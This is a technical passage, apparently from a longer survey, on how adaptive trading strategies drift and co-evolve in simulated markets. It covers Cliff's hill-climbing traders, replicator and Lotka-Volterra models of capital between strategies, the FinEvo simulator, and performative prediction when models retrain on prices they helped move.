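That result depended on the common starting point. When Cliff gave each trader a random starting strategy between −1 and +1, the traders gathered in several clusters instead of one. In one 30-day run, the buyers reached a stable pattern by about day 13, with six of them near −0.9, eight near −0.1, three near +0.3 and thirteen near +0.7. The pattern held for nine days, during which each trader made roughly 150,000 trades. Around day 22 it broke down, although nothing outside the market had changed. The cluster at −0.9 became unstable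 first, the one at +0.3 merged with the one above it, and the buyers near −0.1 scattered. Anyone who tested these buyers in the second week and again a week later would have concluded that they had finished learning.

Perhaps 30 days was too short. Cliff ran eight markets for 300 days each, again from random starts. In four, the buyers seemed to settle into two clusters after an early period of change. In the other four, they took longer or never clearly settled, and some buyers switched from one cluster to another after day 200, by which time each trader had made around 3.5 million trades. Cliff found no pattern in the timing or direction of the switches.

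The sellers' strategies were much more stable. In all eight runs, most sellers moved quickly to about +0.9, a few went to about −1, and both groups stayed there to the end. Part of this difference comes from how Cliff set the price ranges. A seller starts from its own estimate of the highest plausible price, whereas a buyer's range always starts at the lowest price the market allows, which is far below anything a seller would accept. Cliff knew of a correction but left it out of these runs, and he reports that the omission makes the buyers' strategies diverge from the sellers'. He also thinks that different supply and demand could reverse the roles. The buyers' instability is therefore not a general property of buyers, and it might differ in a market that treated both sides alike.

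### Profit lost to patient traders

Every trade in these markets creates a combined profit of 40, the gap between the buyer's limit of 100 and the seller's limit of 60. The price only determines how the two traders split it. The market's total profit therefore depends on how many trades take place. A patient trader delays trades by waiting for a better price, and a trader on the other side may be waiting too.

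In the 300-day runs, total profit became almost constant within the first 50 days. From then on, when the buyers as a group earned more, the sellers earned less. The level of total profit differed between runs, staying at about 93 to 95 on Cliff's scale in two markets and never rising above 90 in two others. Markets with more patient traders (those with *s* below zero) earned less, and a straight line through the eight runs accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in profit over the last 50 days. Eight runs is a small sample, though the mechanism is easy to follow.

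The patient traders stay patient, even though they earn much less, because the loop only tries values close to the current one. A trader on the lower peak near −1 earns less if it takes a small step away, so it goes back. To get from −0.9 to +0.7, it would have to cover 160 times the standard deviation of one mutation, much of it through strategies that earn less than the one it left. Cliff concludes that such inefficiencies can become locked in, apparently indefinitely, even though every trader is always trying to earn more.

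### Telling whether a market has returned to an old state

Cliff used recurrence plots because sixty strategies cannot be plotted on a flat map. Physicists developed these plots for systems with many variables. A recurrence plot is a square grid with time along both sides, and a cell is dark when the system's states at the cell's two times are close to each other.

If a system goes through the states A, B, C, A, B, C over six hours, hour 4 matches hour 1, hour 5 matches hour 2 and hour 6 matches hour 3. The dark cells for these matches form a diagonal line. If the system stayed in state A the whole time, the whole square would be dark. If it never repeated a state, only the main diagonal would be dark, because each hour matches itself.

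Cliff recorded all 60 values of *s* every hour and measured the distance between two hours by squaring each trader's change, adding the squares and taking the square root. He chose to count a distance below 0.387 as a return. That threshold is √(60 × 0.05²), the distance when every trader's *s* has changed by 0.05. It is about 2.5 per cent of the greatest possible distance, √(60 × 2²) or 15.492, which occurs when every trader has gone from one end of the range to the other.

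This test is strict. A single buyer that moves from −0.9 to +0.7 changes the distance by 1.6, four times the threshold, even if the other 59 haven't moved. And if all the traders hover around fixed values with a standard deviation much above 0.035, two snapshots of the same settled market will usually count as different states.

The measure also depends on which trader uses which strategy. All the buyers have the same limit price, so if two of them swap strategies, the strategy mix stays the same, but the plot can show a new state. To test whether the mix has drifted, it would be better to sort the buyers' values from lowest to highest, do the same for the sellers, and compare the sorted lists.

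In a plot of one market's first week, the traders stayed close to any given state for about seven hours on average and never returned once they had left it. Cliff also did longer runs of six markets, each lasting 1,500 simulated days and taking about 280 hours of computing. In five of them, the traders did return to old states. In one of these five, they returned after day 1,200 to the region of strategies they had occupied around days 300 to 500. In another, they returned more than 1,000 days, or over five billion simulation steps, after leaving. In the sixth market, the traders spent days 200 to 700 in one region and days 900 to 1,300 in another, then moved on to strategies they had not used before.

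Cliff describes the five markets as cyclic. The word is weaker here than in matching pennies, because a market can return to an old state once, by an entirely different route. Cliff points to revisited regions, but only long diagonal lines in a recurrence plot would show that a sequence had repeated. He also identified the returns by eye and circled them by hand, and did not calculate how many would occur by chance alone.

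### How much of the movement is built in

Two features of the loop keep strategies changing regardless of what other traders do. The mutations never get smaller, so a trader keeps trying other strategies after it has found its best one. And when two values earn almost the same, the trader picks between them at random. Even the lone seller kept fluctuating after it reached its peak, though no one else in its market was learning. Changes in strategy alone are therefore not evidence that adaptive traders unsettle one another.

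By a rough calculation, this noise alone could move a trader across nearly a third of the whole range in a 300-day run, if the 60-trader runs used settings similar to the lone seller's. The lone seller climbed from 0 to about 0.85 in roughly 8.5 days, or 0.1 a day. Assuming it compared two values in each round of the loop, it would gain only about 0.004 per round on average even if it always recognised the better one, so it must have gone through at least 25 rounds a day. A trader for whom all strategies earn the same, choosing between its two values at random 25 times a day, would typically wander about 0.1 in nine days and 0.6 in 300 days.

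Pure wandering does not explain everything Cliff saw. Thirty buyers wandering independently would spread out, but Cliff's buyers gathered at four values and stayed there for nine days. Wandering also does not explain why nearly all the sellers moved to +0.9 and stayed there for the rest of the 300 days. Differences in profit clearly hold many strategies in place, but it is still not known why a trader sometimes leaves one.

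The other traders may have changed so much that the peak under the trader's strategy disappeared. That would be co-adaptation, in which several agents adapt at once, each to an environment that includes the others. Or the peak may still be there, and a run of unlucky comparisons moved the trader off it. Cliff attributes the end of the nine-day pattern to chance co-evolutionary interactions, which could describe either explanation.

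The obvious first test would be a random-walk comparison, which would run the same market but have each trader keep one of its candidate values at random, regardless of what it had earned. If clusters formed, broke up and came back as often as in the real runs, the profit motive would not explain the pattern. Such frequent returns seem unlikely in the random version. Sixty traders who each wander 0.6 together end up about 4.7 from where they began, 12 times the threshold for a return, and with so many independent directions they would hardly ever get back.

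The market's returns to earlier arrangements after hundreds of days are less surprising than they might seem, because they need not involve 60 independent movements. The sellers mostly stayed where they were. If, say, only three buyers were still switching, each between two clusters, there would be just eight possible arrangements, and random switching would keep repeating them. The returns are therefore good evidence that profit confines the traders to a few strategies, but only weak evidence that the traders move in a cycle because they react to one another.

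A more informative comparison would be to freeze 59 of the traders during a stable period, let the remaining one keep learning, and repeat this for each trader in turn. If the learner left its cluster about as often as in the full market, the noise in its own loop would be enough to explain the switches. If it stayed, changes in the other traders would have to be part of the cause. Cliff's five runs with a lone seller weakly suggest that the other traders matter, because the seller never left its peak after reaching it. But those runs lasted only 30 days, and the seller was on the highest peak available, which is the hardest one to leave.

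Cliff also mentions shrinking the mutations over time, which he did not try. If the strategies then settled at values from which no trader could gain by moving, the constant noise would have been the cause of the earlier restlessness. However, a trader whose mutations have shrunk to nothing cannot move even if the others have made its strategy a bad one. One would therefore have to map how each trader's profit at the end varies with its strategy, to check whether it could still gain by moving.

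Running the market with several fixed mutation sizes avoids this problem. With mutations half as large, a trader that follows a rising slope needs about twice as many rounds to cover the same distance. A trader that wanders at random needs about four times as many, and one that must cross a dip in profit by luck may need far more. So if halving the mutation size made switches only about half as frequent, moving peaks would be the likelier cause. If switches nearly vanished, noise would be the likelier cause. The trial periods would have to be longer, since smaller mutations produce differences in profit that are smaller and harder to tell from luck. *FinEvo* (2026), a more recent simulated market, has separate terms for selection, innovation and random disturbance in its equation for the strategy mix, which would make it easier to switch off one at a time.

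### Other ways of learning in the same market

Cliff changed the learning rule in 2022. In *Metapopulation Differential Co-Evolution of Trading Strategies in a Model Financial Market*, he replaced hill climbing with differential evolution, under which each trader keeps a private pool of strategies and builds new ones by combining old ones. To challenge one value in the pool, the trader picks three others, *a*, *b* and *c*, and tries

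*a* + *F*(*b* − *c*)

where *F* is a fixed number that sets the size of the steps. Results beyond −1 or +1 are cut back to the end of the range. The new value replaces the old one if it earns more.

This rule automatically shrinks the mutations, because *b* − *c* gets smaller as the values in the pool grow more alike. Each trader would eventually stop exploring, so Cliff added a mechanism that detects convergence within a pool and breaks it up. He reports that the traders' total profit was far higher than with hill climbing.

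In *Differential Weight and Population Size of PRDE Traders* (2023), Herbert describes a rule that applies when the standard deviation of a trader's pool falls below 0.0001. The trader then replaces one of its values with a random number between −1 and +1. This gives a trader stuck in the patient mode regular chances to discover an urgent strategy, however far it is from the trader's current values. By Herbert's account, the change of method could double the traders' profit. But it also prevents them from settling completely. Herbert points out that a trader with four values in its pool can never have all four at +1, because the arrival of the fourth triggers a replacement at once. Continued movement in such a market therefore doesn't show whether its traders would have settled without the rule.

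Herbert varied the learning rule's settings in markets of 30 traders over 100 days, with limit prices of 60 and 140. The traders' strategies stayed spread over the whole range when *F* was 0 but gathered at the two extremes when *F* was 2. In pools of 14 values, over 60 per cent of the traders were using very urgent strategies (above 0.5) after 40 days when *F* was 2, against about 45 per cent when *F* was 0.8. The exchange, the limit prices and the number of traders were the same in each case, so the learning rule accounts for much of the observed pattern. This also applies to Cliff's clusters, which formed among hill climbers with small mutations and might never form among other learners on the same exchange.

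Herbert, also at the University of Bristol, followed up on the long hill-climbing runs using Cliff's simulator, but he did not rerun the hill climbers, so his work is not a replication. In 2023 Cliff moved on to populations of ZIP traders in *Co-Evolution Causes Instability* and *Recurrence-Plot Visualization and Quantitative Analysis of Long-Term Co-Evolutionary Dynamics*. ZIP is an older type of adaptive trader with between 8 and 60 adjustable numbers, depending on the version. The evidence for the 1,000-day return is still a single run of a single program, but Cliff has published the code, so another group could check it with fairly little effort.

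Alexandrov and colleagues went beyond the one-number trader by letting strategies be whole computer programs. In their example, 50 of the 100 buyers bred new programs over 40 generations, starting from Shaver. More profitable programs were more likely to pass parts of themselves on to the next generation, with random changes. Profits rose quickly at first and then fell for the rest of the run. The researchers attribute the fall to buyers competing on price and so reducing their own margins. A program that improves on the best price by two cents beats one that improves on it by one, but loses to one that improves on it by three. By generation 30, the most profitable program was improving on the best price by 34 units at a time.

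They report only one successful run of this kind. Still, the objection about noise applies less easily to the drift in this run, because the programs moved in a consistent direction and the market's rules explain why. The run also shows a limit of recurrence plots. Two programs can have different text but behave identically, as when one subtracts 34 and the other subtracts 14 and then 20. Comparing text would therefore miss an old strategy that returned in a different form, and for complicated programs there may be no practical way to tell that two of them do the same thing.

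### Identical limit prices and no outside news

In Cliff's markets, all buyers have the same limit price, all sellers have the same limit price, and there are equally many of each. Any price from 60 to 100 is acceptable to everyone, and supply and demand don't single one out, so the traders repeatedly bargain over how to divide the same 40. On a real exchange, people value an asset differently, and some cannot trade at the going price. A buyer with a limit of 72 in a market that trades at 80 gains nothing from urgency. Cliff's runs cannot show whether such differences would steady prices and strategies, or make profit depend on strategy differently for each trader and so make the whole market harder to settle.

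Herbert has some evidence that the difference matters. In a second set of experiments, he spread the limit prices evenly between 60 and 140 and added ZIP traders alongside his own. The most profitable settings earned 322 per cent more than the least profitable, compared with 22 per cent more in the uniform market, and a setting's performance in one market had no significant relationship with its performance in the other. He changed the limit prices and the opponents together, so either could be responsible. He also measured profit rather than how long strategies stay unchanged, so these experiments don't show how varied limit prices would affect Cliff's stable spells.

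The absence of news helps the experiment by ruling out news as the cause, which is the explanation a risk manager would normally try first, but it also makes the results harder to apply. News changes what many traders can earn at the same moment. It might push patient traders out of their poor local optimum and so recover some of the lost profit, or it might keep all the traders' strategies changing so much that nobody could detect the slower drift.

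The timescales don't carry over either. The number of strategy changes in a simulated day depends on how many values each trader tries and how long it tries each one. An agent that revised its strategy ten times as often could go through the same number of revisions in a tenth of the time. Cliff's longest runs measure how many trades and revisions a quiet spell can last, so applying them to a real trading agent would require knowing how often that agent learns.

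## How money moving between strategies changes the market

Cliff's traders kept revising their own strategies. A market can also drift when every trader keeps its original strategy, because profitable strategies gain capital and so have more influence on prices. Farmer and Lo, in *Frontiers of finance*, compare a strategy to a biological species and the capital invested in it to the species' population.

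### Shares that grow with relative profit

Suppose strategy *i* holds a share *x*ᵢ of all the money in a market and reinvests a rate of return *r*ᵢ. Let *r̄* be the average return on all the money, so that larger strategies count for more. The share then changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

This is the same replicator equation that described matching pennies, with each strategy's share of capital replacing the probability of showing heads. A strategy can make money every year and still lose share if the others earn higher returns.

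In an invented market with three strategies, trend followers buy what has been rising, value investors buy what looks cheap, and index investors hold everything. Value investors always earn 6 per cent a year and index investors always earn 4 per cent. Trend followers would earn 14 per cent if they held almost none of the market's money, but their return falls by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point they hold, because they increasingly compete for the same trades.

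| Year | Trend followers' share | Their return | Value investors' share | Index investors' share | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.0% | 40% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 25% | 9.0% | 41% | 34% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 6.3% | 42% | 19% | 5.7% |

At the start, trend followers earn 6.4 percentage points more than the average, so their share grows by 6.4 per cent of itself each year. Around year 20, the value investors' share falls slightly even though their profits haven't changed, because the average return has risen above 6 per cent. Trend followers eventually settle at a 40 per cent share, where they also earn 6 per cent, and value investors hold the rest. A firm that tested the trend strategy in year 0 would have measured a return of 12 per cent, but the same code earns about half that fifty years later.

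### Where the falling return comes from

The example simply assumes that returns fall with size. Farmer, in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, a paper that he first drafted in 1994, derives this from the way orders move prices. In his model a market maker fills every order and shifts the logarithm of the price by the net order divided by a constant, the market's liquidity. Anyone who buys at the same moment as others therefore pays more. The profit that strategy *j* gets from the presence of strategy *i* is proportional to

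σᵢσⱼ[ρᵢⱼ(1) − ρᵢⱼ(0)]

Here σ measures how much each strategy's holdings vary. The term ρᵢⱼ(0) is the correlation between the two strategies' holdings at the same moment, and ρᵢⱼ(1) is the correlation between *i*'s holdings now and *j*'s holdings one step earlier. Strategy *j* gains when it buys before *i* and loses when it buys alongside it. Two traders who actively trade the same strategy always reduce each other's profits.

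A strategy's own trading costs it money in the same way. Those costs grow with the square of its capital, while its gains from other strategies grow only in proportion to its capital. As its capital grows, total profit therefore rises, peaks and then falls, while the return on each dollar falls linearly, as in the example above.

When traders in the model reinvest their profits, the capital behind each strategy follows the generalised Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe predators and prey. Depending on the model's parameters, that capital can settle, cycle or move chaotically. But the traders as a group lose money to the market maker, so their capital dwindles to nothing unless dividends or outside investors replace the losses.

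One strategy's growth can also create an opening for another. Farmer shows that simple value investing leaves a pattern in prices from which a small trend follower can profit. A trend follower with a short horizon can in turn profit from slower ones, but not from copies of itself. When a trader exploits a price pattern, its early buying moves part of the pattern one step earlier. A trader who reinvests until profits vanish removes the original pattern entirely, while one who stops at the most profitable size removes half of it. If several traders compete independently and each stops at its most profitable size, less of the pattern survives; by Farmer's formula for their capital, nine would leave a tenth of it.

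Farmer expects selection to remove profitable patterns over years to decades, because good strategies take time to identify and funds take time to grow. He estimates that it takes about four years of trading to be reasonably confident that a good strategy isn't just lucky. A fund that earns 25 per cent a year and grows only by reinvesting takes about ten years to become ten times larger.

### Returns that depend on the whole mix

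Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, replaced this price rule with one in which the price adjusts until demand equals supply. Their simulated market has value investors, trend followers and noise traders. The noise traders trade mostly at random, with a slight tendency to buy when the stock is cheap. To see how returns depend on the amount of money behind each strategy, Scholl and colleagues held those amounts constant, ran the market for a long time, and repeated this for many different mixes.

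Across most ways of dividing the money, each strategy did best when it had a small share. At one mix, with about 43 per cent of the money behind noise traders, 34 per cent behind value investors and 23 per cent behind trend followers, all three earned 2.05 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for simply holding the stock.

Near that mix, an extra percentage point of wealth for trend followers lowered their own annual return by about 0.19 points. The same increase for noise traders lowered theirs by less than 0.01 points. Each strategy also benefited when either of the others grew. But when value investors held 55 per cent of the money, trend followers and value investors had a predator-prey relationship, in which more trend followers hurt value investors and more value investors helped trend followers. In Farmer's equations such effects are roughly constant, and Scholl and colleagues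 conclude that simple Lotka-Volterra equations describe their market poorly. They leave open whether financial markets have lasting predator-prey oscillations.

They then let the strategies reinvest. On average, most starting mixes moved towards the point of equal returns, but single runs barely followed that path because of luck. After 200 simulated years, the mix was often more than 20 per cent away from it. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of performance, divides a strategy's average return by the standard deviation of its returns. Scholl and colleagues calculate that if one strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than another's, it takes about 400 years to establish the difference at two standard deviations. Until then, much of the money that moves between the two strategies moves because of chance differences in their returns.

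These movements changed how the market behaved. In one 200-year run, the wealth of the three groups accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in volatility and 33 per cent of the variation in mispricing. Volatility was highest when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were rich. The three trading rules never changed, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the market's shift from calm to turbulent.

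### Traders who switch rules

Reinvestment moves money slowly, but a trader can drop one rule and adopt another overnight. The economists William Brock and Cars Hommes modelled this in the 1990s. In one of their models, producers must decide how much to supply before they know the price. They can assume for free that the price will be the same as last time, or pay a cost *C* for an accurate forecast. The share who pay is

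*n* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*D*))

where *D* is how much more the accurate forecast earned last time, after its cost. The number β, the intensity of choice, sets how strongly producers respond to profits. At zero they ignore them, and when β is very large nearly everyone adopts the rule that has just done best.

Let *x* be the gap between the current price and its steady value. If supply responds twice as strongly to price as demand does, each gap follows from the last:

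*x*(new) = −[2(1 − *n*)/(1 + 2*n*)] × *x*(old)

If nobody pays for the forecast, the gap between the price and its steady level doubles and changes sign every period. The gap shrinks if more than a quarter of producers pay. At the steady price, though, the free forecast is also correct, so producers gain nothing by paying. The share who pay, *n*, then falls to 1/(1 + *e*^(β*C*)), where *C* is the cost of the forecast and β is how strongly producers favour the more profitable option. This share is above a quarter only if β*C* is below about 1.1. With *C* = 1 and β = 1, 27 per cent of producers pay and small gaps shrink by 5 per cent a period. With β = 2, only 12 per cent pay and small gaps grow by 42 per cent a period.

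The gaps can't grow forever, because large errors make the accurate forecast worth buying again. Suppose β is 5 and the forecast's advantage is the square of the latest price change, minus its cost of 1. A gap of 0.10 becomes −0.20, then 0.38, then −0.69. That last change is large enough to raise the share of producers who pay from 3 to 67 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 0.20. Most producers then stop paying, and the swings grow again. Brock and Hommes found that as β increases, prices in their model go from stability to cycles and then to chaos.

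This seems to conflict with a result from Scholl and colleagues, who varied the rate of reinvestment from 0.1 to 3 times profits and found little effect on how fast their market approached its long-run distribution. But at returns of about 2 per cent a year, even the highest rate adds only about 6 per cent a year to a strategy's wealth. In the producers' market, by contrast, nearly two-thirds of the participants change rules in one period, and the profits they respond to are not affected by chance. Faster switching probably matters most when it is quick compared with the market's reactions.

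*Artificial economic life* (Palmer, Arthur and colleagues, 1994) describes an artificial stock market studied by a team at the Santa Fe Institute. Each trader holds a set of forecasting rules and keeps scoring their accuracy. From time to time, a genetic algorithm replaces the weak rules with new ones, made by copying, combining and altering successful rules. Selection therefore acts on the rules inside each trader as well as on the traders themselves, through their success in the market. The market does not necessarily reach an equilibrium and can produce bubbles, crashes and persistently heavy trading.

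The later version of the market, described in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996), is known mainly for its comparison of learning speeds. The market came close to the textbook equilibrium, in which everyone's expectations are correct on average, only when traders explored new rules slowly. When they explored faster, rules based on past prices took hold. This is probably because a trader can score its own rules reliably only if the other traders' rules change slowly. If enough traders adopt a rule that expects rising prices to keep rising, their buying can even make the rule accurate for a while.

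### Inside FinEvo

*FinEvo* combines selection by profit with traders that learn individually. Its 20 agent types include fixed trading rules, neural networks that forecast prices, reinforcement learners, and agents built on the language model GPT-4o-mini. They trade in a continuous double auction. Every five simulated minutes, the program updates the share *x* of the population behind each type *k*:

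new *x*ₖ = (1 − μ) × *x*ₖ*e*^(β*V*ₖ + noise) / (sum of the same expression over all types) + μ*m*ₖ

Selection depends on *V*ₖ, a smoothed estimate of what type *k* earns. With the standard setting of β = 2, a type whose estimate is 0.1 above another's grows 22 per cent relative to it in one update. The noise, or perturbation term, represents outside shocks. Without the noise and μ, the rule is the multiplicative weights update from matching pennies.

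The innovation term has μ = 0.05, so at each update it replaces 5 per cent of the population with a randomly drawn mix *m* of the existing types. Despite its name, it never creates a new strategy. It works more like immigration and prevents any type from dying out. An eight-hour session has 96 updates, so this term alone would erase half of any type's lead in about 70 minutes and more than 99 per cent of it by the end of the session.

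The researchers ran each setup 128 times. In one experiment, they introduced good or bad news around midday. Good news spread the population over more types, while bad news concentrated it in the language-model agents. They also switched off each term in turn and counted how often the most common type changed.

| Version | Average share of the largest type | Changes of leader |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 34% | 4 |
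| No selection | 7% | 14 |
| No innovation | 53% | 1 |
| No perturbation | 38% | 3 |

The 14 changes of leader without selection can come from tiny random changes in share, because with 20 types, equal shares would be 5 per cent each and a type could lead with only 7 per cent. The fall from 4 changes to 1 without innovation is more informative, because it shows that most changes of leader depend on the term that keeps bringing losing types back.

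*FinEvo* also divides short-run changes in the shares into parts due to selection, innovation and perturbation. In its formula, the selection part depends on random variation in the profit estimates and leaves out steady differences in profit. A large selection part therefore doesn't mean that better strategies are gaining share.

In a simulated trading day based on the news of 7 July 2025, 15 of the 18 listed agents lost money. The forecasting networks TimeMixer and Informer gained 674 and 433 per cent, while the losers lost between 43 and 92 per cent. Returns this extreme in one day can hardly be ordinary trading profits. They may include capital that the simulator moves between agents after each update. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For example, one language-model agent lost 69 per cent of its money but had a Sharpe ratio of 16, which would normally indicate excellent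 performance.

The agents' rankings changed with market conditions. All four language-model agents lost more than half their money on that July day, although the researchers report that such agents generally ranked higher over longer rising and falling markets. Informer beat two of them in the rising market, and a reinforcement learner beat two in the falling one. *FinEvo* presents these changes as something that isolated backtests, which run one strategy on recorded prices, would miss. However, it compares its results only with two other market simulators and reports no backtest ranking of the same agents. Backtests on a rising year and a falling year can also produce different rankings, so the changes alone don't show that interaction between agents caused them.

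The researchers could measure the difference by recording prices from one simulated day and running each agent alone on the recording, with its orders leaving prices unchanged. They could then compare how the agents rank in these solo runs with how they rank in the shared market, and repeat the shared runs with the same news but different starting mixes. If the ranking changed with the mix, the other agents would have to be the cause.

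### Where the comparison with biology fails

In Farmer's version of the analogy, capital allocation plays the role of natural selection, and the creation of new strategies plays the role of mutation and recombination. Reproduction corresponds to reinvesting profits and attracting investors. The analogy works reasonably well for a fund that grows by earning money. It works less well for creating strategies, because people usually design one to exploit an opportunity they have noticed, while biological mutations are random. Strategies also lack the barriers that keep species from interbreeding, so a programmer can combine parts of two different ones.

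Deliberate imitation causes a bigger problem because it can spread a strategy much faster than reproduction spreads a species. A thousand traders can copy a strategy in a week, before it has earned any of them money, and they may copy a bad one. Farmer warns that some strategies look good by luck after several years of trading. If 20 worthless strategies have independent, normally distributed returns, the chance that at least one of them will beat zero by two standard deviations is about 37 per cent. Investors who pick the best record may then move a great deal of capital to a strategy with no advantage. A model in which a strategy's share of capital grows only with the profit it earns would miss this shift.

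The effect of copying on the original trader also depends on when the copiers trade. If they make the same trade at the same moment, everyone's profit falls. If they buy after the original trader has bought, they push up the price of what it already owns. In the replicator equation, both cases appear only as growth in the strategy's share.

A fund manager who knows that more capital would reduce profits can also turn investors away, and Farmer notes that his reinvestment equations no longer apply when this happens. Under the replicator equation, a strategy whose share reaches zero can never return, but in a real market anyone who still has the code can restart it.

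### How closely the models match real markets

*Time series properties of an artificial stock market* (LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, 1999) reports that the Santa Fe market reproduces several known features of real price series. Such matches are weak evidence for selection, as Farmer's comparison with data illustrates. He simulated value investors and trend followers and compared the results with American share prices and dividends from 1889 to 1984. In both the simulation and the data, prices strayed from a rough measure of value, sometimes for decades. He had chosen the settings partly to match the volatility of real prices. He also kept each group's capital fixed, so the simulation produced realistic-looking swings without any selection by capital.

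Scholl and colleagues took the growth and volatility of dividends from market data and set the noise traders' randomness to match real volatility. But they call their market a toy model and did not fit its mix of strategies to real traders. Fitting the mix would require records of who traded with whom, which most researchers cannot get.

*FinEvo* uses real news from 2022 and from 2024 to 2025 but generates its own prices, and its selection, innovation and perturbation settings are not calibrated to any market. It produces more extreme price moves than the two rival simulators. The researchers take this as a sign of realism, but their comparison table does not include a real market. When they applied *FinEvo* to four American shares, including Apple and Tesla, they changed only the volatility and the news schedule. The language model's training data may also have included reports of some of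 the events. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter much, since the agents never receive future prices, but they did not test it with news that could not have been in the training data.

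## Trading models retrained on prices they helped to make

A trading firm can train a forecasting model on recorded prices, trade on its forecasts for a while, and then retrain it on newer prices. If the firm's trades are large enough to move the market, the newer prices partly reflect the old model's forecasts. The retrained model makes different forecasts, which lead to different trades and different prices. This is strategy drift, even though the firm schedules the retraining.

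A single equation shows what can happen. Measure prices in cents above a reference level, and suppose that

price = *a* + *e* × forecast

Here *a* is the price when the firm forecasts zero and stays out of the market, and *e* is how far the price moves when the forecast rises by one cent. If a high forecast makes the firm buy, its buying pushes the price up and *e* is positive. If a forecast of a high closing price makes investors wait until the close to sell, their sales push the closing price down and *e* is negative. At each retraining, the firm sets its forecast to the last price. With *a* = 10 and a first forecast of 0, the forecasts are as follows.

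| *e* | Successive forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| −1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates without end |
| −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | Swings ever wider |

A forecast of *a*/(1 − *e*) reproduces itself. Each retraining multiplies the distance from that value by *e*, so the forecasts converge on it if *e* lies between −1 and 1. In the producers' market that Brock and Hommes modelled, the free forecast had an *e* of −2, which is why the gap doubled and changed sign every period.

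When *e* is 0.5 and the forecast has reached 20, the model is exactly right every time, yet the price would be 10 if the firm stopped trading. Accurate forecasts therefore don't show that a model has little effect on its market.

Smaller updates fix some of these problems. If the firm moves its forecast only halfway to the last price, an *e* of −1.2 gives forecasts of 0, 5, 4.5 and 4.55, which have almost settled. But if *e* is above 1, the forecasts keep moving further in one direction, and smaller updates only slow them down.

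### The general condition for settling

Real models have many parameters, and their data vary randomly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition for this general case. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write θ for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss (a score for errors) on the data that the previous model produced. The condition uses three constants:

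- ε, the sensitivity of the data. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution shifts by at most ε. The shift is the smallest average distance that one would have to move probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- β, the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss, as the parameters vary, changes by at most β when the parameters or a data point change by one unit.
- γ, the curvature of the loss. That slope rises by at least γ for each unit of change in the parameters, so the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

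If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single model from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the one-line case with squared errors, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the size of *e*, so the condition is again that *e* lies between −1 and 1.

The model at the end of this process is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. According to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), such a model does not need retraining. Another model might still have a lower loss on the data it would produce itself. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models are close when ε is small and the loss changes only gradually with the data.

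They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 then produces an outcome of 1, a forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, and no forecast matches the outcome it produces. A firm that sells its whole position when a forecast crosses a threshold could create such a jump.

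The theorem does not directly cover neural networks, whose loss is generally not bowl-shaped in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits markets, where other traders react to a firm's orders and never see its model's parameters.

For retraining on limited samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below γ/(2β), and they guarantee only that the model gets within a chosen distance of the stable one and stays there. In the one-line case with *e* = 0.5, the feedback is stable, but the model still changes at every retraining if random events add noise to prices. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1 cent for each price, the forecasts vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about 1.15 cents, or 0.12 cents if the firm averages 100 prices before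 each retraining.

### Several models retraining at once

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever a firm deploys it. This assumption fails when another firm is also retraining. Suppose two firms affect the same price:

price = 10 − 0.6 × (first firm's forecast) − 0.6 × (second firm's forecast)

If only one firm retrains, its *e* is −0.6 and its forecasts settle. If both firms' forecasts start at zero and both retrain together on the last price, their forecasts are always the same and their combined *e* is −1.2. The price then swings ever wider, although each firm would have found its own model stable in a test against an unchanging rival.

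With several models, the condition has to limit their combined effect. The argument for one model extends to this case. Let ε₁ measure how far the first firm's data shift when all the models change together, ε₂ the same for the second firm, and so on. If every firm's loss has the same β and γ, joint retraining settles when

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + …) < γ/β

For the two firms above, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 1. The condition also depends on how strongly rivals' models move prices, so a firm can't check it by measuring only its own effect.

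The timing of retraining also matters. If the two firms take turns to retrain, the price goes 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6, 5.1, 3.0, 5.2 and settles near 4.5. In this example, retraining at the same time is enough to destabilise the market.

### Neural networks that trade and retrain

In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) simulated this loop with trained forecasting models. On each date, investors trade a claim that pays out once, one period later. Each investor has a noisy private signal about the payout. One group, 55 per cent of the market, also uses a neural network to read 16 dates of public history, including past prices. The other 45 per cent rely on their signals and the current price. Shimao gave a larger network to none, half or all of the first group and ran each version from three starting points, giving nine markets.

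In each round of retraining, Shimao froze every model, ran the market to generate about a million observations, and retrained the models to predict payouts. All the new models then entered the market together.

The main measure, *J*, is how clearly prices reveal the investors' private clues. When the whole first group switched to the larger network, *J* fell by 6.75 per cent before anyone retrained. After six rounds of retraining by both groups, the fall was 8.47 per cent, once Shimao had subtracted the changes that retraining caused in markets without the switch. When only the 45 per cent of investors who had not switched retrained, they added 3 percentage points to the fall. They kept the same kind of model but learned to trade differently because the other investors' new software had changed the prices.

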